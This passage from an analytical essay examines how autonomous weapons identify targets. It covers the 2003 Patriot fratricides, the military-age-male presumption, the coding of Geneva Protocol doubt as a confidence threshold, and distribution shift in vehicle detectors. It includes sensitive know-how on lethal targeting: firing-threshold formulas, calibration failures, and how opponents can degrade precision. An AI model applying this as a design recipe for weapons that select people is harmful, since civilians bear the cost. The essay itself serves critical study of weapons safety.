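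All three premises were false that night. There were many more friendly aircraft than anti-radiation missiles, the jet did not reply, and the battery was badly placed to receive any other evidence. That evidence might still have arrived, since the crew had about a minute to decide and the inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the jet as its flight path changed.

The inquiry listed eight contributory factors, including the classification criteria, the rules of engagement, and the jet's IFF transponder and route. Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that there was no single cause. US Central Command, which ran the war, gave a narrower account, attributing the misidentification to the failed transponder and finding that the crew had followed the rules without negligence, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed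 in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Both accounts can be true, since the rules the crew followed were at fault. But an engineer who read only the American statement would repair transponders without changing the classification criteria.

The commander who reviewed the British inquiry recommended that every aircraft check its IFF with a controller after take-off, and that pilots get a cockpit warning for every way the IFF could fail. Both measures make it more likely that a friendly aircraft can send the reply on which the presumption depends.

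### The F/A-18

On 2 April a Patriot unit near Karbala in central Iraq shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. Official and expert accounts agree that the system had reported a ballistic missile, but they disagree about the cause.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported Central Command's summary of the shootdown. One battery mistook the jet for a missile and told the command centre, which also labelled the track a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made all three groups more confident, and the command centre ordered the launch. Their agreement was weaker evidence than three independent judgements would have been, because they used the same type of system and the command centre had already heard from the first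 battery.

CNA (2018), an American military research organisation, adds that an E-3 radar aircraft had tracked the two jets in White's flight and reported them as friendly. The Patriot system also tracked them but listed them as unknown, because it never linked its tracks to the E-3's. It then classified the leading jet as a missile that would land inside the area it was defending. In this account, the evidence that the jet was friendly was available in time but was attached to the E-3's track rather than the Patriot's.

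John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, describes another error in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He writes that radar interference created a false missile track, and that the interceptor flew towards the nonexistent missile, switched on its own seeker, and found the F/A-18. If he is right, a rule that waits for an IFF reply to show that an object is friendly could not have corrected the track, because there was no aircraft at that position to reply.

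Riggs, a reporter whose account is in the AI Incident Database, saw operators facing both kinds of error. Some of the missiles on their screens did not exist, and others were actually friendly American aircraft. The public evidence does not establish which kind of error led to White's death.

Whether the Patriot fired also depended on a default. In semi-automatic mode it holds its fire unless an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that crews could take a second look, but left the system in automatic mode. According to Hawley, the officer in charge at the battalion ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. The batteries under his command were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. CNA likewise describes an automatic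 launch a few seconds after an operator changed the firing units' status. In automatic mode, the Patriot meets the American definition of an operator-supervised autonomous weapon system.

Central Command said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley writes that an Army board had recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the missile in flight, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair.

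### Two errors in eleven engagements

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 Patriot engagements by American units during the invasion. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles and two were against friendly aircraft, so 18% of the engagements were mistakes. The Defense Science Board rated eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. Another six Iraqi missiles were not fired on because of where they were going to land, according to a Central Command spokesperson cited in Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*.

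The precision of these engagements was therefore 9 in 11, or 82%. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights, or about 0.005%. Eleven engagements are too few to estimate either rate closely, but the rates differ so much because targets were rare, as they were on the truck's road.

The Defense Science Board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at 4,000 to 1. If each flight produced one track and 1% of replies failed, a track that didn't reply would be hostile about 2% of the time. The board noted that Patriots had made perhaps millions of observations of friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely failure could be expected to happen.

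The board identified three shortfalls. Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. Air defence systems did not share and match their tracks in the way people tended to assume. The largely automatic operation would suit a heavy missile attack but was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft. The board recommended more operator control, which would require new software, displays and training.

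In a third incident, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The Defense Science Board states that the pilot fired because he mistook the battery for an enemy missile site. According to AP, the F-16 used an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt nobody. So an anti-radiation missile did hit a Patriot battery within two days of the Tornado's loss, but a friendly aircraft fired it.

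### Men of military age

The most disputed presumption about people treats men of military age as combatants. In May 2012 the New York Times, citing several officials, reported that when the Obama administration counted deaths from drone strikes, it in effect classed every military-age man killed in a strike zone as a combatant unless explicit intelligence proved him innocent after his death. In the form used above, A is a military-age man killed in a strike zone, B is proof that he was a civilian, and C is "combatant".

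The government rejected this description. A White House fact sheet in 2013 and a report by the Director of National Intelligence in 2016 stated that men of military age may be non-combatants, and that the United States did not treat all such men near a target as combatants. These statements deny a blanket rule, but they would be compatible with a weaker default of treating a man as a combatant only when officials knew nothing else about him.

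The newspaper described a rule for counting the dead, but people often cite it as a rule for choosing targets. The counting rule can hide the failures of a targeting rule. Suppose strikes kill 100 men, 40 of them civilians, but investigators can prove that only five were civilians. The official record will then list 95 combatants and five civilians. Anyone who checks the presumption that the men were combatants against that record will find it right 95% of the time, when it was right only 60% of the time.

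The evidence on choosing targets consists mostly of reports about signature strikes and single cases in which people made the decision. In May 2011, American soldiers in Kunar, Afghanistan, saw four people digging and moving rocks near a spot from which attackers had fired on them before. According to CNA, none of the four wore a headscarf, so the soldiers believed they were men, and one seemed to have a weapon slung over the back. The soldiers had been attacked every day for a week, and their commander approved a strike in self-defence. It killed a girl and wounded four other people, all aged between 6 and 17. They had been cutting grass with sickles. The presumption that people without headscarves were men failed because they had used their headscarves to carry the grass.

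A strike in Uruzgan in February 2010 failed at a later step. Analysts watching drone video told the drone's crew that a convoy included children, but the ground troops who had to decide whether to attack never learned of this. Helicopters fired on the vehicles and caused 23 civilian casualties. The pilots stopped when they saw people in the brightly coloured clothes that Afghan women often wear.

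Officials defended the counting rule to the New York Times by arguing that people found with a senior al-Qaeda figure are probably not there by chance. That argument has some force for a remote compound but very little for a town. The town in the previous section has 10,000 adults, of whom 100 are fighters. If all the fighters and half the adults are men, learning that someone is a man raises the probability that he is a fighter from 1% to 2%. Even at the compound, the men may include relatives, drivers and neighbours, and their status is hard to prove after a strike in a place that investigators cannot visit.

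The law presumes the opposite, that a person is a civilian when there is doubt. No public evidence shows that an army has written the military-age presumption into an autonomous weapon. The closest reported practice is the check on Lavender's targets, in which officers listened only for a man's voice.

### Reading and correcting the rules

The main argument for written rules is that people can read them. The RAF inquiry could compare the Patriot's criteria with the missiles Iraq was known to have and state exactly what was wrong. If a neural network had learned from examples that a fast, silent, descending object is a missile, the same mistake would have been spread across a very large number of numerical weights, and investigators would have had to infer it from the network's behaviour.

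People can also correct a written rule without collecting new data. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* reports that the US Army's manual later allowed Patriot crews to engage aircraft only in manual mode, in which a person decides whether and when to fire. For ballistic and anti-radiation missiles, crews may use either manual or automatic mode, and typically use automatic.

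Both jets would still have qualified for automatic engagement under the new rule, because the Patriot had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 a ballistic missile. The rule protects an aircraft only after the system has recognised it as an aircraft. Other changes gave more protection, because the Army added oversight to engagement decisions and the Air Force kept the authority to approve shots. But Hawley wrote in 2017 that incidents like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software.

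A more basic objection is that people write down the rule and leave out its premises. An engineer at the company that built Patriot once told Hawley that the logic of its automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, almost anything Safeguard detected on a missile's course would have been hostile, and a miss would have done enormous harm. Patriot works at lower altitudes, among friendly aircraft. According to Hawley, the Army adopted the automatic mode without thinking critically about this difference. A reviewer could have read every line of the logic without finding an error, because it did not state the premise that almost any target would be hostile, which was false for Patriot.

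Some people knew the premises were weak. Hawley reports that operational tests before the war had shown that Patriot misclassified tracks, but software upgrades did not fully fix the problem and the findings did not reach crews' training. When a rule treats any track that doesn't reply as hostile, nobody using it has a reason to check how often replies fail.

The same gap appeared in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* describes the Navy's investigation, which found that the ship had mistaken the jet for an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi movement. The IFF fault was in the ship this time, rather than in the aircraft as with the Tornado. The ship's system had failed repeatedly during the voyage, and the sailors on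 watch did not know it was not working. Investigators also blamed poor training, faulty data links and the captain's decision to shoot.

Designers can turn some premises into conditions that the software checks. A better rule would allow a conclusion from silence only if the codes are loaded and the receiver has recently picked up replies from other aircraft. No such check can reveal a failed transponder in the aircraft under suspicion, so the designers would also have to write down the failure rate they assume. If the Patriot's rule had included the condition "valid only if fewer than one reply in 9,000 fails", the poor results from training exercises would have contradicted that condition before the war.

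## Doubt about civilian status and how it can be coded

Under the law of armed conflict, an attacker must presume that a person whose status is uncertain is a civilian. To build this presumption into a weapon, a programmer has to turn "doubt" into a condition that software can check. The usual candidate is a confidence threshold, which prevents the weapon from firing unless the classifier's score is high enough.

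### What the treaty requires

The rule comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 50, if there is doubt about whether someone is a civilian, "that person shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 52 has a similar rule for objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt, an attacker must presume that the enemy is not using them for military action.

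An old army truck is not normally dedicated to civilian purposes, so the wording of Article 52 does not clearly protect a farmer who drives one. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue that doubt can still rule out an attack on such an object. They also report that the drafters set no standard in the treaty for how much doubt is enough to presume civilian status. Delegates rejected an Australian proposal to presume that a person is a civilian until their status was "otherwise established", and a Belgian and British proposal to end the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to expect a hostile act.

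*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) compares the different standards that armed forces have since chosen. Britain gives people the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". Norway permits an attack if the person is more likely than not a lawful target, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Under the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the treaty, attackers should seek more information even if the doubt is slight, a standard many lawyers reject as unrealistic in war. Only Norway's standard translates directly into a number, a probability above 50%.

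Article 57 adds a duty to do everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. Sari divides this duty into four tasks: gathering information, judging how reliable it is, deciding whether the law permits an attack on such a target, and confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one the information describes. The duty concerns a particular person or object, not a class, and it lasts until the attack. A UN tribunal examining the 1991 shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. The judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

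When deciding whether a precaution is "feasible", attackers may consider military disadvantages such as delay or greater risk to their own troops. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, argues that a precaution is feasible if its benefit to civilians outweighs those disadvantages. Using the disputed reports about Lavender as an example, Wolf argues that the duty to take feasible precautions applies at every stage: deciding which groups are lawful targets, choosing how to recognise their members, classifying each person, and finding that person for the attack. A score threshold controls only the classification. If a man is 99% certain to be a fighter, but there is a 10% chance that his civilian brother now has his phone, a strike on whoever carries the phone has about an 89% chance of hitting a fighter.

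### The American position

The United States has not joined the Protocol. An earlier edition of the Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* denied that the presumption was part of customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. Schmitt and Schauss note that this edition still forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative" grounds.

The department changed its position in the July 2023 edition of its manual. According to *The Presumption of Civilian Status in Cases of Doubt* (2025), published by the Lieber Institute, a law-of-war centre at the US Military Academy, the manual now requires commanders to start from a presumption of civilian status. Critics objected that this goes beyond customary law and could severely constrain the armed forces. Sari notes that, under the 2023 manual, a man may not be attacked solely because he is of military age.

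The change sets a commander's starting point but not how much evidence justifies an attack. Sari describes the American test as an honest belief held in good faith, which has no obvious numerical value. American forces have sometimes adopted stricter tests as policy. Ground troops in Afghanistan and Iraq needed "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate, and a 2013 policy required "near certainty" for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields. Schmitt and Schauss warn against inferring a legal threshold from such policies.

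### From doubt to a threshold

The proposal to code doubt as a threshold rests on four premises:

1. Doubt about a person comes in degrees that a probability can express.
2. The system's score is that probability.
3. The system's list of classes covers everything it may meet.
4. One level of probability, chosen before launch, separates acceptable doubt from unacceptable doubt.

If all four are true, a designer can code the presumption in one line that treats everyone as a civilian unless the score exceeds the threshold. Sari accepts that a system that does not fire below a set confidence level gives effect to the legal presumption.

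The threshold itself can come from the costs of the two possible errors. Let p be the probability that a person is a lawful target, Cw the cost of a wrongful attack, and Cm the cost of missing a lawful target. Attacking is a mistake with probability 1 − p, and holding fire is a mistake with probability p:

Expected cost of attacking = (1 − p) × Cw

Expected cost of holding fire = p × Cm

Attacking has the lower expected cost if (1 − p) × Cw is less than p × Cm. Rearranged, this gives

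p > Cw / (Cw + Cm)

If a wrongful attack counts 99 times as much as a missed target, the threshold is 99 / (99 + 1), or 0.99. If the two errors count equally, the threshold is 0.5, the same as Norway's standard. Conversely, a designer who sets the threshold at 0.85, as in the truck example, has in effect decided that a wrongful attack is only about 5.7 times as bad as a missed target.

Schmitt and Schauss propose a related comparison as an interpretation of the law. They multiply the value of an attack's intended effect by the probability of achieving it, and compare the result with the harm of a misidentification multiplied by its probability. When the target is a person, the chance that the weapon kills is the same on both sides and cancels out. If a hit is also certain to produce the intended effect, the comparison reduces to the threshold above. They present it as an aid to thinking and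 warn against applying it mechanically.

The formula's only options are to attack or to hold fire, but Article 57 often requires further checks first. If p is 0.995, the formula permits an immediate attack, even if the munition could easily circle once more and get a clear view of the person's hands. In that case the attacker has not yet done everything feasible to verify the target. The threshold can therefore apply only after the feasible checks are finished.

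### When the score is not the probability

A score of 0.99 may not mean a 99% chance of being right. If conclusions with that score are right only 90% of the time, 100 of every 1,000 attacks at that score will be wrongful instead of the 10 the designer accepted, even though the software followed its rule exactly. Engineers can measure the gap between the scores and the actual accuracy and adjust the scores, but the correction holds only for conditions like those in which they measured it.

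A change in prevalence alone can undo the correction, just as it lowered precision on the truck's road. Suppose half the people on a test range play fighters, and a score of 0.99 is right 99% of the time there. In a town where civilians outnumber fighters by 99 to 1, the same score is right only 50% of the time.

The list of classes can cause a similar error. An object that fits no class on the list, like the fire engine in the truck example, still gets a score for each listed class, and one of those scores can be very high. This is because many classifiers calculate a raw number for each class, and the scores depend only on the differences between these numbers. Suppose a model has just two classes, "fighter with a rifle" and "farmer with a hoe". A clear picture of a rifleman might get raw numbers of 6 and 1, which convert to a score of 0.993 for "fighter". A surveyor with a tripod fits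 neither class and might get −4 and −9, but the difference is still 5, so the surveyor also scores 0.993 as a fighter and passes the 0.99 threshold.

Engineers can add a class for "other", but the model will recognise only the kinds of "other" that resemble its training pictures. The law handles such cases more simply. As Sari points out, it defines civilians by exclusion, so anyone who does not belong to the armed forces or another listed category of fighters is a civilian. A classifier with a learned "civilian" class reverses this, because people are safe only if they resemble the civilians in its training data.

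### One number for every target

Schmitt and Schauss reject a single legal threshold because they think the acceptable amount of doubt depends on the target and the situation. They would accept more uncertainty for a more valuable target. Suppose the 0.99 threshold was set for an ordinary fighter, and letting a commander escape would be ten times as bad as letting that fighter escape. The threshold for the commander would then fall to 99 / (99 + 10), or about 0.91. At that threshold, the attacker accepts about nine wrongful attacks in 100 instead of one.

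The ICRC's 2009 guidance on civilians who take part in fighting also makes the acceptable level of doubt depend on circumstances, including the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a mistake would cause. Sari calls the search for a fixed threshold "misconceived" for similar reasons, but accepts coded thresholds. These positions are compatible if a commander chooses the number for a particular mission and a reasonable commander would accept it there. A manufacturer could not then choose one number for every war in which customers might use the weapon.

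Letting the threshold vary creates another problem because the formula has no lower limit. If missing a target would be four times as bad as killing a civilian by mistake, the threshold is 0.2. The system could then attack someone who is probably a civilian, which would largely defeat the presumption of civilian status in Article 50. Schmitt and Schauss accept that speculation never justifies an attack, but their inequality does not include that limit.

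The legal scholar Adil Haque proposes a stricter rule, which would always require a reasonable belief that the person is a combatant, however valuable the target. The required certainty rises steeply as the target's value falls, because Haque considers killing an innocent person morally worse than failing to stop a dangerous one. A designer could code such a minimum, but would have to base it on a moral or legal argument because the cost formula does not set a minimum.

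### Whether legal doubt is a probability

Even a perfectly calibrated score may not measure what the law means by doubt. Suppose reliable intelligence shows that 199 of the 200 men in a camp are fighters. Each man then has a 0.995 probability of being a fighter, which exceeds the 0.99 threshold. The software could attack all 200 without assessing any of them individually, although one is a civilian.

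This would be harder to justify under Haque's test, which considers whether the evidence about a person is weighty enough to support a belief, as well as which conclusion it favours. The duty to verify also concerns the particular person. A defender of thresholds could reply that a picture is only statistical evidence too, since some people who look like fighters are not. But unlike the figure for the whole camp, a picture might show which of the 200 men is the civilian.

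The ICRC argues that no formula or numerical value in a target profile can capture the context that determines a person's status or how a truck is being used. Its example is a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. Attacking the thief is unlawful if he wants to sell the weapons, but lawful if he is taking them to help the enemy, for as long as his participation in hostilities lasts. A camera could record the same movements in either case. Partly for this reason, the ICRC wants a treaty that bans the use of autonomous weapons to target people.

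Sari disputes the ICRC's wider position that people can never hand legal assessments to a machine. When an operator launches a weapon that will find its own target, the operator does not yet have a particular person or object to verify. If the law reserved all verification to people, every autonomous weapon would be illegal, a conclusion that neither the ICRC nor most states accept. Some lawyers reply that words such as "doubt" and "recognise" presuppose a human mind. Sari answers that the presumption prescribes what must happen when information is insufficient, whoever or whatever applies it.

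The argument is strong as a reading of the treaty, but it does not show that a machine can do the task. Sari permits full delegation only if the system can verify targets well enough and the military benefit outweighs the likely harm to civilians. Other things being equal, people must verify a target themselves if they can feasibly do so with more confidence than the machine.

The Israeli Harpy, one of Sari's examples, is a loitering munition that searches for radar signals matching a stored library of enemy air defences. The signal is almost what makes the radar a lawful target, so the operator can make most of the legal judgement in advance. A weapon that recognises vehicles by learned visual features relies on a less direct link between what it detects and the legal reason for attacking. For a fighter without a uniform, no known sensor reading is as closely tied to the legal reason for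 an attack as the radar signal is.

### A person carrying a long object

Suppose a munition's camera shows someone crossing a field at dusk with a long object over one shoulder. The classifier gives "rifle" a score of 0.995. If the designer applied the 0.99 threshold to this score, the munition would attack.

The threshold was meant for the probability that the person is a lawful target, not the probability that the object is a rifle. Civilians carry guns to protect themselves from looters, and some governments relax their firearms laws during a war, according to the Lieber Institute article. If only 40% of the people who carry rifles in this district are lawful targets, the probability is about 0.40 and the system should not fire. Better cameras will not raise it above 0.40 unless they also show something about the person's role.

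On Schmitt and Schauss's approach, the answer depends on facts the picture doesn't show. The person might be walking towards an insurgent camp, which makes them more likely to be a lawful target, or soldiers nearby might be under fire, which makes waiting more dangerous. A munition could use these facts only if someone sent them to it in a form it could process. The ICRC would not let an autonomous weapon make this choice at all.

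Grimal and Pollard (2020), in *“Embodied AI” and the Direct Participation in Hostilities*, challenge the ICRC on what kind of doubt triggers the presumption. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance, an act counts as direct participation if it is likely to cause enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to support one side against the other. Grimal and Pollard accept the presumption where an attacker doubts whether someone is a civilian, but would decide case by case, without a presumption, where the attacker suspects that a civilian is taking part in the fighting. This shifts some risk from soldiers to civilians, who can often avoid suspicious situations, though Grimal and Pollard admit that this is not always possible.

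Their article is about whether civilian robots could take part in a war, not about targeting software. Their distinction is hard to code for use in the field because the same image raises both kinds of doubt. The person shown may be a member of an armed group, a civilian who has joined the fighting for an hour, or a farmer with a hoe. A designer could label everyone with a long object a "suspected participant" and so avoid the presumption.

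A farmer has no reason to leave the field if he does not know that a camera has mistaken his hoe for a rifle. Nils Melzer, who defended the ICRC's approach, made the related point that soldiers' doubt often comes from where a civilian is, such as near a checkpoint, rather than from anything the civilian has done. If a designer drops the presumption of civilian status, someone still has to choose the software's default for weak evidence.

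### A fighter who surrenders

Suppose a fighter has just put down a rifle and raised both hands, and the classifier correctly gives "fighter" a score of 0.999. A threshold on that score would permit the attack, but Additional Protocol I prohibits attacking anyone who is *hors de combat*, or out of the fight, through surrender, wounds or sickness. Article 50 does not cover this case, since nobody doubts that the person is a fighter, but Article 57 also requires the attacker to verify that the Protocol does not prohibit the attack.

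The software therefore needs to estimate the probability that the person is a fighter who has not surrendered. The ICRC doubts that it can do so reliably. In sensor data, someone laying down a weapon and raising their hands may look much like someone about to shoulder it and fire. Some states treat a white flag as surrender, and others treat it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier may wave incoherently or lie still.

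Surrender can also happen faster than the software responds. Suppose the system averages its score for "fighter who has not surrendered" over ten seconds. If the score is 0.999 for nine seconds and falls to 0.10 in the last second, the average is still about 0.91, which passes the 0.85 threshold in the truck example even though the latest evidence points clearly to surrender. A rule that uses only the newest score would react faster, but one bad frame could make a surrendering soldier look hostile again.

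Grimal and Pollard agree that surrender can never count as taking part in hostilities. That protects a civilian who had joined the fighting and stopped, but members of the armed forces are lawful targets because of their membership, so their protection depends on the separate rule on surrender. A designer also has to decide what the weapon does when a gesture is unclear. If it treats every unclear gesture as surrender, enemy soldiers can stop it by raising their hands and then resume fighting. If it treats unclear gestures as hostile, it will kill some people who have given up.

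## What happens when the inputs change

A threshold or false alarm rate describes a system only under the conditions in which someone measured it. Those conditions can change when snow falls, an army pulls back its trucks, or a new make of lorry comes on the market. Distribution shift is the engineering term for a difference between the data used to build or test a system and the data it receives in use. The software stays the same, so the system can become unreliable without showing any fault.

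### Kinds of distribution shift

Let X stand for an input, such as a picture of a truck, and Y for the truth about it, here "military" or "civilian". P(X, Y) is the probability of meeting a given picture together with a given truth. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, define distribution shift as a difference in this probability between training and use:

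P(X, Y) in training ≠ P(X, Y) in use

This joint probability equals P(X) × P(Y given X), and also P(Y) × P(X given Y). The common kinds of shift each change one of these factors:

| What changes | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs (covariate shift) | P(X) changes, P(Y given X) stays the same | The munition flies at night or over snow |
| How common each class is (label shift) | P(Y) changes, P(X given Y) stays the same | The army withdraws most of its trucks |
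| What an input means (concept shift) | P(Y given X) changes, P(X) may stay the same | Farmers buy the army's old trucks |

The kinds of shift overlap. When military trucks become rare, any picture of a truck is less likely to show a military one, so label shift usually changes P(Y given X) as well. Label shift is still distinct because military trucks look the same as before and only become less common.

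Covariate shift has many causes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures and then used at night. It also lists blurred cameras, worn mountings that vibrate, software that confuses Celsius with Fahrenheit, and heavier fog than the designers expected. Some situations are missing from the training data because collecting examples would cost too much or be too dangerous, as is often the case with pictures of an enemy's vehicles.

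Darkness can cause errors even though a military truck is the same object at night, because a model learns how pictures relate to labels only where it has examples and extrapolates elsewhere. Hodge and colleagues separate two cases that a tester could easily confuse. A car built for Europe might meet a Chinese road sign, which is outside its operating envelope, or a rare European sign, which is inside the envelope but which the model may have had too few pictures to learn. For the munition, snow could be on the list of approved conditions but almost absent from the training pictures, so a commander who kept strictly to the list would still be relying on the model's extrapolation.

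Engineers can partly correct for covariate shift by giving some training pictures more weight. Liu and colleagues describe the standard method, which weights each picture by its probability in use divided by its probability in training. If snow appears in 5% of the training pictures and 50% of those in use, each snow picture gets a weight of ten. The method requires an estimate of the conditions of use, which a manufacturer supplying a weapon to several customers may not have. It also requires more than a handful of snow pictures, because a model given only three will mostly learn the particular trucks in them.

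### One detector in changing traffic

Suppose a vehicle detector has a sensitivity of 95% and a false alarm rate of 2%. Testers measured both on a road where 200 of every 1,000 vehicles were military. The table follows it through two changes, with average numbers per 1,000 vehicles:

| Situation | Military vehicles | False alarm rate | Correct marks | Wrong marks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
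| As tested | 200 | 2% | 190 | 16 | 92% |
| The army withdraws | 10 | 2% | 9.5 | 19.8 | 32% |
| An unfamiliar civilian truck also appears | 10 | 10% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |

In the second row the army's departure alone brings precision down to 32%, as the precision formula in the first section predicts.

The third row adds covariate shift. A new civilian flatbed now makes up a tenth of civilian traffic. It resembles the military trucks in the training pictures, so the detector wrongly marks 82% of these flatbeds, but still only 2% of other civilian vehicles. This raises the overall false alarm rate from 2% to 10%.

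Engineers can correct for a change in prevalence if nothing else has changed. They don't need to know the truth about any vehicle, only the share that the detector marks. If Q is that share, S the sensitivity and F the false alarm rate, the prevalence P is

P = (Q − F) / (S − F)

In the second row the detector marks 2.93% of vehicles, so P = (0.0293 − 0.02) / (0.95 − 0.02), or 1%, which is right. In the third row it marks 10.85%. Engineers who don't know about the new flatbed will still use 2% for F. The correction for label shift will then give them a prevalence of about 9.5%, or 95 military vehicles instead of ten, and they may mistake the covariate shift for a sign that the enemy is coming back. They would also calculate a precision of 83%, when the real figure is 9%.

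Now suppose the army sells 50 old trucks to farmers, and its own ten remaining vehicles are of the same model. Precision drops a little further, to about 6%. More seriously, a picture of this model now has only a 17% chance of showing a military vehicle, because only ten of the 60 on the road belong to the army. If engineers retrained the detector with up-to-date labels, the best it could do from appearance alone would be to give each of the 60 trucks a score of 0.17. That score would be perfectly calibrated, but no picture, however sharp, could show which ten trucks are military.

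### An opponent who adapts

Enemy soldiers, unlike the weather, adapt to the detector. They notice which vehicles survive and repeat what those crews did. An average over test conditions therefore overstates how well the detector will work against them. Suppose it finds 99% of military vehicles in nine test conditions and 59% in a tenth. Its average sensitivity is 95%, but if the enemy learns about the tenth condition and can create it, sensitivity could fall to 59%.

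An opponent can also lower precision without fooling the detector. If it moves military traffic to other roads or hours while civilians keep driving, the prevalence falls, as in the second row of the table. Some opponents gain from wrong strikes, which use up munitions and discredit the attacker, so they may not want to help the system tell soldiers from civilians.

Liu and colleagues describe training methods that minimise the error under the worst distribution in a set of possible ones, rather than the average error. This is closer to the problem an opponent poses. But these methods protect only against the distributions in the set, which people choose before they have seen what the opponent will do.

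### Measured drops in accuracy

Much of the public evidence on the size of these effects comes from civilian images. A group led from Stanford University published WILDS, a widely used collection of tests, in 2021. In one test, a model learns to recognise 62 kinds of buildings and land use from satellite images taken before 2013, then classifies images from 2016 onwards. It got 53% of the later images right overall, but only 32% in Africa, the worst region. When the researchers mixed later images into the training data, accuracy in the worst region was about 49%, so a large part of the loss came from the shift rather than the difficulty of the images.

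Another WILDS test uses a model that detects tumours in microscope images of tissue from different hospitals, which stain and scan their slides differently. The model was right 93% of the time when its training data included slides from the hospital in the test, and 70% of the time when it did not.

Both tests are still useful for judging a test report, although neither contains a military vehicle and later models score higher, so the absolute numbers are out of date. A single accuracy figure of 53% would have hidden the 32% in Africa. Switching to another hospital's slides lowered accuracy by 23 percentage points, although the disease was the same. A manufacturer who replaces the munition's camera with a newer one should therefore not assume that the old results still apply.

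### How a model and a rule reinforce each other

Written rules can limit the harm from a model's mistakes. A ban on firing near a hospital protects an ambulance in the car park, whatever score the classifier gives the ambulance. This works as long as the model and the rule fail for different reasons, but a single change in conditions can cause both to fail.

The detector marks 10% of the 990 civilian vehicles in the last row of the table. Suppose 10% of those 990 also drive after curfew, when the rule from the truck example presumes that a vehicle is hostile. An engineer who treats the two conditions as independent will multiply the rates and expect 1% of civilian vehicles, about ten, to meet both. But farmers bought most of the new flatbeds and have started moving crops at night to avoid air raids. If 60 of the 99 civilian vehicles out after curfew are new flatbeds, the detector marks 82%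 of those 60 and 2% of the other 39. That makes about 50 civilian vehicles that both the detector and the rule treat as hostile, five times the engineer's estimate.

The damage can also build up over time. Suppose one of these flatbeds gets a score of 0.91. The rule layer accepts the score because it exceeds the threshold of 0.85, even though only about 9% of marked vehicles in this traffic are military. The tracker then labels the truck "military". To stop labels from flickering on and off, a designer may set a lower threshold for removing a label than for assigning it, say 0.30. If the truck then turns side-on and its score drops to 0.50, it keeps the label, even though that score would be too low to assign it.

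The system now updates on any later evidence from the wrong starting probability. Say the truck stops near a depot and then turns off the main road, and each of these is twice as likely for a military truck as for a civilian one. With correct arithmetic, the two observations together raise the probability that the truck is military from 9% to 28% if the system starts from the true value, and from 91% to 98% if it starts from the wrong one.

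A label can determine what counts as evidence. If one rule treats a military truck that slows down as hiding, and another treats one that speeds up as fleeing, almost anything the driver does will count as confirming that the truck is military. The mistake can spread to other records. A barn where the truck spends the night becomes a suspected depot, and the two men who unload it become suspected fighters. An analyst who opens the file a week later finds a truck, a depot and two fighters in one place. These look like four separate pieces of evidence, but they all depend on one score from one picture.

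Designers can limit this by storing all observations with their sources, not just the conclusions drawn from them, so that the software can recalculate those conclusions when somebody corrects an observation.

### An outdated record in Minab

A target database can contain presumptions too. If it lists a site as military and nobody has entered evidence of a change, planners keep treating the site as military. When the site changes but its entry doesn't, the same input means something different, as happened with the picture of the old army truck.

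On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an attack destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. Airwars, a London group that tracks conflicts, identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children, none older than 13, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The building had once been part of the Revolutionary Guard base next door. Just Security reports that satellite images show it was separated from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that the school had a fence, bright paint and playgrounds. The school also had a website, according to the title of Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*.

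The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. In June President Trump said of the attack, "I don't think it was us", and in July he acknowledged that old intelligence or an American mistake might have led to it. The evidence for an American strike is much stronger than these remarks suggest. Just Security reports that a preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were probably responsible, and Reuters describes video of a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile, hitting buildings near the school.

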